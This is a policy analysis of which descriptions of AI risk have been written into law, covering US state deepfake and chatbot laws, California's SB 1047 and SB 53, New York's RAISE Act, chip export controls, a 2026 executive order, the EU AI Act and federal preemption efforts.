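An official can cite a comment without following its advice. Tran and colleagues describe Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. When an agency cited a public comment, it left the rule's binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time. Agencies often cited comments they went on to reject, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love's explanation is that a rule is easier to defend in court if the agency can show that it considered the objections.

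Even when agencies change a rule in response to comments, the change may be minor. *When Will They Listen?*, an older study published by the Mercatus Center, found that, on rules with large economic effects, agencies changed something on 42% of the issues commenters raised. They did so more than half the time when a comment only asked for clearer wording, but significantly less often when it asked for a different policy. Comments on a rule's legal basis got much more detailed replies than others but rarely changed the policy, so the length of an agency's reply is a poor measure of an institute's influence.

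Conversely, an institute can have influence without being cited. A search for citations might well have missed RAND's drafts for the 2023 executive order and the internal strategy behind the chip controls, which former CSET staff helped to write. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out private briefings, lobbying and people who change jobs.

The Senate rejected Thierer's proposal for a moratorium on state AI laws, but a few months later he was back before legislators at the House Judiciary hearing, setting out options that included a general moratorium. The subcommittee's chairman, Darrell Issa, said it was "perhaps the last" hearing before members began work on a bill. Thierer's access to legislators had kept the idea on Congress's agenda but had not yet made it law.

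## Which descriptions of AI risk are written into law

Legislators turn few of the proposals they hear into law. In 2025, American state legislators introduced 1,208 AI bills and enacted 144, according to MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025*. A description of AI risk that gets into law may also bring duties and penalties, so laws are a harder test of influence than citations or testimony.

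### Risks in the AGORA collection

MIT's AI Risk Initiative used a language model to rate how well about 1,000 AI laws and proposals in the AGORA database cover a standard list of risks.

| Covered by the most documents | Covered by the fewest documents |
|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | Welfare and rights of AI systems |
| Failures of governance | Several AI systems interacting badly |
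| AI that is unreliable or not capable enough | Loss of economic and cultural value |
| Loss of privacy | Concentration of power |
| Lack of transparency | Environmental harm |

MIT's list of risks includes discrimination and loss of control over AI, but neither is among the five most or least covered. The most covered risks don't belong to any one frame. For example, people worried about criminals, China or hospital records could all be concerned about a security weakness. Concentration of power and environmental harm are common concerns of groups such as AI Now, so their low ranking gives some support to the complaint that governments neglect what those groups study.

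The ranking is a rough guide at best. Most of the documents are American federal proposals, many of which never became law. MIT also found that the language model tended to overrate how well documents covered a risk when they used governance vocabulary, which may be why governance failures rank so high.

*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* compares the wording of individual laws with descriptions of five subjects. A program cuts each document into overlapping passages of 200 words. It turns each passage, and each of 31 definitions such as "whistleblower protections", into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then compares a passage's list, a, with a definition's list, b:

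similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The result, on a scale of 0 to 100, is higher when the meanings are closer. For each definition, the program keeps only the best-matching passage. A subject's score is a weighted average of the results for its definitions. Testing requirements, for example, make up 25% of the safety score and whistleblower protections 10%.

| Document | National security | Safety | Civil and human rights | Industrial policy | Antitrust |
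|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act | 42.9 | 40.8 | 47.3 | 40.2 | 44.0 |
| California's SB 53 | 50.9 | 55.3 | 52.1 | 49.3 | 48.4 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 50.3 | 53.3 | 53.1 | 50.9 | 47.4 |
| EU AI Act | 51.6 | 58.1 | 55.6 | 44.4 | 47.4 |
| American export rule on chips | 34.2 | 31.6 | 32.2 | 37.3 | 35.8 |
| Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws | 53.1 | 49.3 | 53.5 | 52.3 | 50.6 |
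| Sherman Act | 40.7 | 36.5 | 38.8 | 36.1 | 41.2 |

The Sherman Act of 1890 is the foundation of American antitrust law, yet it has a lower antitrust score than the EU AI Act. A longer document has more passages that could match closely, so comparing scores between documents makes little sense.

Scores within a document can mislead too. Trump's order against state AI laws got its highest score on civil and human rights, because the program measures whether a text discusses a subject, not whether it protects anyone. The chip rule scored higher on industrial policy than on national security. The researchers also scored SB 53 twice, perhaps using different parts of it, and its safety scores were 55.3 and 43.9. That difference is larger than the gap between SB 53's highest and lowest scores in the table.

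Six commercial language models scored SB 53 against the same definitions, and all gave it between 50 and 79 for safety and less than 24 for everything else. The researchers think such models overlook a law's secondary purposes, but the models' scores are probably closer to how a person would read the law when the aim is to find its main frame. When the researchers sorted 883 AGORA documents, their program and two commercial models disagreed mostly about whether a document belonged under safety or national security. Anyone measuring the competition frame would need to settle that question.

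### State laws by subject

Counts of state laws are more useful, although the people counting disagree about what an AI law is. MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation for clients, counted 144 AI laws for 2025. New York University's Center on Technology Policy counted 159, plus 37 on data centres. For the first half of 2026, the university counted 109 AI laws and 28 data-centre laws, according to *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026).

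| Subject | Laws | Period | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes | 67 | 2025 | MultiState |
| Any AI duty on private companies | 28 | 2025 | MultiState |
| Data centres | 28 | January–June 2026 | Babwah Brennen |
| Companion chatbots | 14 | January–June 2026 | Babwah Brennen |
| Health insurers' use of AI | At least 6 | January–June 2026 | Babwah Brennen |

Most of the laws in these counts address near-term harms. Deepfake laws alone made up 47% of MultiState's total for 2025. In 2026 states turned to companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. Engine, a group that lobbies for start-ups, reports in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* that Washington's law requires these chatbots to identify themselves as non-human and respond to users who mention self-harm.

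Only a few states have passed laws on catastrophic risk from AI. California and New York did so in 2025. By July 2026, Connecticut had copied just their whistleblower protections, and Illinois legislators had passed a bill that also requires yearly outside audits.

The number of laws is a poor measure of how strong they are. Only 28 of the 144 laws in MultiState's 2025 count placed duties on private companies, and most of those applied to particular industries or uses. Engine describes a 2026 state law, the Curbing Harmful AI Technology Act, that commissioned a study. A tally would count it the same as a law that can cost a company a million dollars.

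Laws against discrimination by AI have done much worse than deepfake laws. Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required developers and users of AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions on matters such as jobs, loans and housing. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Babwah Brennen describes a "near total collapse" of broad protections of this kind across the states that year.

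### Seven texts

The table covers seven of the best-known attempts to regulate AI, one of which failed. The fourth column shows how strong the evidence is that the people in the third column affected the text.

| Law | Main frame | Who drafted or promoted it | Evidence of their effect | Heaviest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act (US, 2025) | Near-term harms | Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar; victims and their families | Strong | Three years in prison |
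| SB 1047 (California, vetoed 2024) | Catastrophic risk | State senator Scott Wiener; three advocacy groups | Strong | Never took effect |
| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Catastrophic risk | Wiener; experts chosen by the governor | Strong | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York, 2025) | Catastrophic risk | State legislators; Governor Kathy Hochul | Strong for Hochul, weaker for outside groups | $3 million for a repeat violation |
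| Chip export controls (US, 2022) | Competition | White House and Commerce Department staff, some from CSET | Fairly strong on design | 20 years in prison |
| Order on frontier models (US, June 2026) | Misuse and competition | White House; AI companies | Partial | None |
| EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models (2024) | Catastrophic risk, with some near-term harms | EU governments and Parliament; outside experts | Strong for the code of practice, weaker for the Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

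### The Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish sexual images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Online platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

A family did more than any think tank to bring about the law. In 2023 a classmate used AI to make fake nude pictures of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas, and her family spent months trying to get Snapchat to remove them. Her mother asked Cruz for help, and he wrote the bill with Klobuchar. Meta and Google supported it, Melania Trump campaigned for it, and the House passed it by 409 votes to 2. Cruz wrote it even though he was also the Senate's leading supporter of stopping states from enforcing their own AI laws, so he evidently didn't think the burdens of regulation always outweigh the benefits.

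Critics, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, warned that platforms would delete lawful material to meet the deadline. Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he planned to use the law himself, saying nobody was treated worse online. The law's effect will depend on who sends removal requests and how carefully platforms check them.

### California and New York

California's SB 1047 is probably the clearest case of a philanthropically funded group helping to write an AI bill. In California, a bill's "sponsors" are outside groups that propose it or help write it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund was one of SB 1047's three sponsors, and Open Philanthropy funded its sister organisation, the Center for AI Safety. The two organisations are legally separate, and Scott Wiener, the state senator who introduced the bill, had his own reasons for wanting it.

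The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure, and to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after a campaign by technology investors.

Newsom then asked for advice from Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047. In June 2025 their group recommended more transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections, and Wiener revised a new bill, SB 53, along these lines. The final law's findings cite the group by name, so the evidence for its influence is stronger than for most claims about experts' influence on AI policy.

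SB 53 keeps SB 1047's focus on catastrophic risk. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The definition covers help with making biological weapons, serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and a model escaping its developer's control. The bill's duties are much lighter than SB 1047's. *AI Companies Are Funding the AGs Investigating Them* (Moore, 2026) reports that large developers must write down how they manage safety and tell the state about critical incidents within 15 days. The largest penalty, $1 million per violation, is less than a millionth of Anthropic's value when it listed.

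New York's RAISE Act was also weakened before it became law. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Hochul negotiated a replacement that was much closer to SB 53 and cut the penalties to a tenth of those amounts. She signed the act in December 2025, the state finalised it in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

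State attorneys general enforce both laws. Large technology and AI companies have given more than $2 million to the two parties' campaign groups for attorneys general since the start of 2025, according to Moore. In May 2026 xAI gave $25,000 to the Democratic group while suing California's attorney general, a Democrat, over a different AI law. Nothing suggests that these gifts changed a case, and attorneys general from both parties have continued to act against AI companies. But donations could influence how strictly states enforce a law after legislators have settled its wording.

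### Chip controls and the June 2026 order

The chip controls of October 2022 show how much effect a single rule can have. The Commerce Department issued them under existing export law, so Congress didn't have to vote. People who deliberately break them can go to prison, and American chipmakers have lost a great deal of business because of them. Officials presented the controls mainly as a limit on China's armed forces.

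The federal government's main text on access to the most advanced models, an executive order Trump signed on 2 June 2026, is much weaker. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) opens in the language of competition, crediting American leadership partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". But its section on these frontier models is mostly about hacking. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the Treasury had 60 days to work with two security agencies on a classified test of models' cyber abilities. Companies can then choose to give the government access to their strongest models for up to 30 days before wider release. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause that prevents officials from treating this section as authority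 for a compulsory licence.

Companies probably helped to shorten the access period in the executive order, though the accounts cited here don't show who persuaded the president. A May draft allowed 90 days of access, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Trump called off a signing on 21 May. A newsletter post, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026), quotes him as not wanting "to do anything that's going to get in the way of that lead". Twelve days after calling off the signing, he signed a version with 30 days.

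Companies have turned out to be less free to refuse the government than the June order alone suggests. Babwah Brennen notes that the administration restricted or delayed the release of several of these models on national-security grounds. In June it used export controls, a tool of the competition frame, to make Anthropic withdraw two models for more than two weeks.

### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

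The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, mostly covered particular uses of AI, such as hiring and policing, and had no separate rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risk, was among those arguing that the Act should cover these models. ChatGPT's success then made the gap hard to ignore. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried unsuccessfully to replace binding rules for such models with self-regulation, partly to protect European start-ups.

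The EU AI Act requires all developers of general-purpose models to document them, publish a summary of their training data and have a policy on copyright. Developers whose models pose "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The Act's introductory text lists a broad range of systemic risks, including help with weapons, loss of control, harmful bias and disinformation.

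A voluntary code of practice, which companies can use to show they comply, is narrower. Independent experts drafted it, and Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on reducing risks. The final version requires companies to consider four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Early drafts also included large-scale discrimination, but the drafters moved it to a longer list of risks that companies should consider. Experts can therefore change a law's emphasis after legislators have passed it, and here they shifted it towards catastrophic risk.

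The Commission has been able to fine developers under these rules since August 2026. It had earlier proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, which contain most of the Act's protections against near-term harms. Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) records a political agreement in spring 2026 to simplify parts of the Act.

### Britain's change of approach

Britain changed its approach in 2023 without passing a law. In March the government published a "pro-innovation" plan that left AI to existing regulators. By November it had hosted an international summit on AI safety and set up what is now the AI Security Institute. Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, attributes the change to a perceived crisis and to a description of AI as a threat to humanity.

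The timing fits, since prominent researchers and executives publicly warned of extinction that May. But Cheung uses an approach to policy analysis that emphasises ideas, and is therefore more likely to conclude that ideas were the cause. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, also wanted an international role for Britain after Brexit, and a summit on AI offered one.

Describing AI as a catastrophic risk affected British institutions unusually quickly but had almost no effect on companies' legal duties, as the institute's continued reliance on their goodwill shows.

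### Federal preemption in December 2026

No federal statute overrides state AI laws. Congress twice rejected such an override in 2025, first in a 99–1 Senate vote and then in December, when Republican leaders left it out of the annual defence bill, according to Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025).

Supporters of the ban on state AI rules combined the regulatory-cost argument with the competition frame. A trade association for large technology companies estimated that a ten-year pause on state rules would save the federal government $600 billion (S&P Global, 2025). The estimate relied on cheaper government purchasing and extra tax revenue from an expected AI boom. Trump also cited competition with China. But the Washington Examiner's *AI regulation ban eludes White House despite defense bill push* reported that lawmakers worried a ban without national rules would let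 deepfakes and scams spread. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, called the proposal "a subsidy to Big Tech", according to StateScoop. Concern about near-term harms therefore helped defeat a proposal backed by the president and much of the industry.

On 11 December 2025, soon after the defence bill attempt failed, Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to sue over state AI laws. Under the order, states with "onerous" laws could also lose some of their federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement suggesting that federal law already overrides parts of laws like Colorado's. The privacy group EPIC replied that the agency has no such power. No court had ruled on the dispute by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast.

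The order still seems to have affected the states. By July 2026, 29 had passed AI laws, down from 39 a year earlier. Child safety and data centres, which the order's preemption plan exempted, were among the busiest areas of state legislation. Babwah Brennen cautions that both would have attracted attention regardless, and finds no clear sign that states with more broadband money at stake held back.

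The leading bill in Congress would replace state laws on catastrophic risk with a federal one. In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought it contained the best federal safety rules proposed so far, but would do more harm than good because it overrode so much state law (Bullock, *Congress Should Do Something*, 2026). Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, said it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

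Representatives Obernolte and Trahan then narrowed the proposal. Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party for the version introduced in July. The bill would stop states from adding duties for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. SB 53 and the RAISE Act consist largely of such duties. The bill would leave in place state laws protecting children and general laws that also apply to AI.

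In return, the federal government would get powers that no state has. It could issue emergency orders to restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $10 million per violation per day, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). Developers could challenge an order in court. Officials could not use any other power to restrict a model on those grounds, which would limit improvised suspensions.

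The bill will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). Under Trahan's revised summary of 19 November, states could keep laws stricter than the federal one, so the next version may override much less state law than the industry had hoped.

### Why some laws pass

The simplest explanation for the large number of deepfake and chatbot laws is that the harms have visible victims. Legislators can immediately understand what happened to Elliston Berry or to a teenager who confided in a chatbot before dying by suicide, but someone whose job application was rejected by biased software may never find out. This explanation works less well for SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which became law although no one had suffered the catastrophes they address.

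Cost to industry explains more of these cases. A deepfake law mainly punishes the person who made the image, while Colorado's original act would have affected every large employer, bank and insurer using AI for important decisions. The best comparison is between SB 1047 and SB 53, which had the same author and governor and described the risk in the same way. Newsom signed only SB 53, which required much less of companies. By then he also had advice from his own expert group, so cost wasn't the only difference.

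Policymakers with a strong motive sometimes adopt rules despite the cost. The Biden administration imposed the chip controls over Nvidia's fierce objections because American officials feared China's military. The EU adopted binding rules despite the doubts of its three largest economies, in part because the European Parliament had made strict AI rules a priority.

Party control matters for some subjects of AI law but hardly at all for others. By July 2026, 69% of states under full Democratic control had passed an AI law that year, compared with 61% of those under full Republican control. Six Democratic states and eight Republican ones had passed laws on companion chatbots or similar products. Only Democratic states have passed laws on frontier models. Republican legislators may object to describing AI as a catastrophic risk, or they may be more reluctant to defy a Republican president who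 opposed such laws.

Public support for AI regulation is too broad to explain why legislators chose particular subjects. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if these slowed development. Yet Smith notes that AI was rarely a leading issue in the 2026 midterm campaigns, which gave politicians little reason to follow voters on any particular bill. Data centres are an exception. Moore cites a Gallup poll in which seven in ten Americans opposed building them nearby, and even Republican states that welcome technology companies have begun to restrict them.

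Incidents and sudden advances seem to affect timing most. ChatGPT's release came before the EU's rules for general-purpose models and Britain's change of approach. Bullock dates a marked change in the Trump administration's attitude to April 2026, when Anthropic announced the hacking abilities of its Mythos model. RAND and others had recommended government testing of advanced models since at least 2023, and the administration had spent months dismissing such concerns. Anthropic's announcement apparently had an effect that years of reports had not, but once officials wanted a policy, they could borrow from proposals that think tanks had already written.
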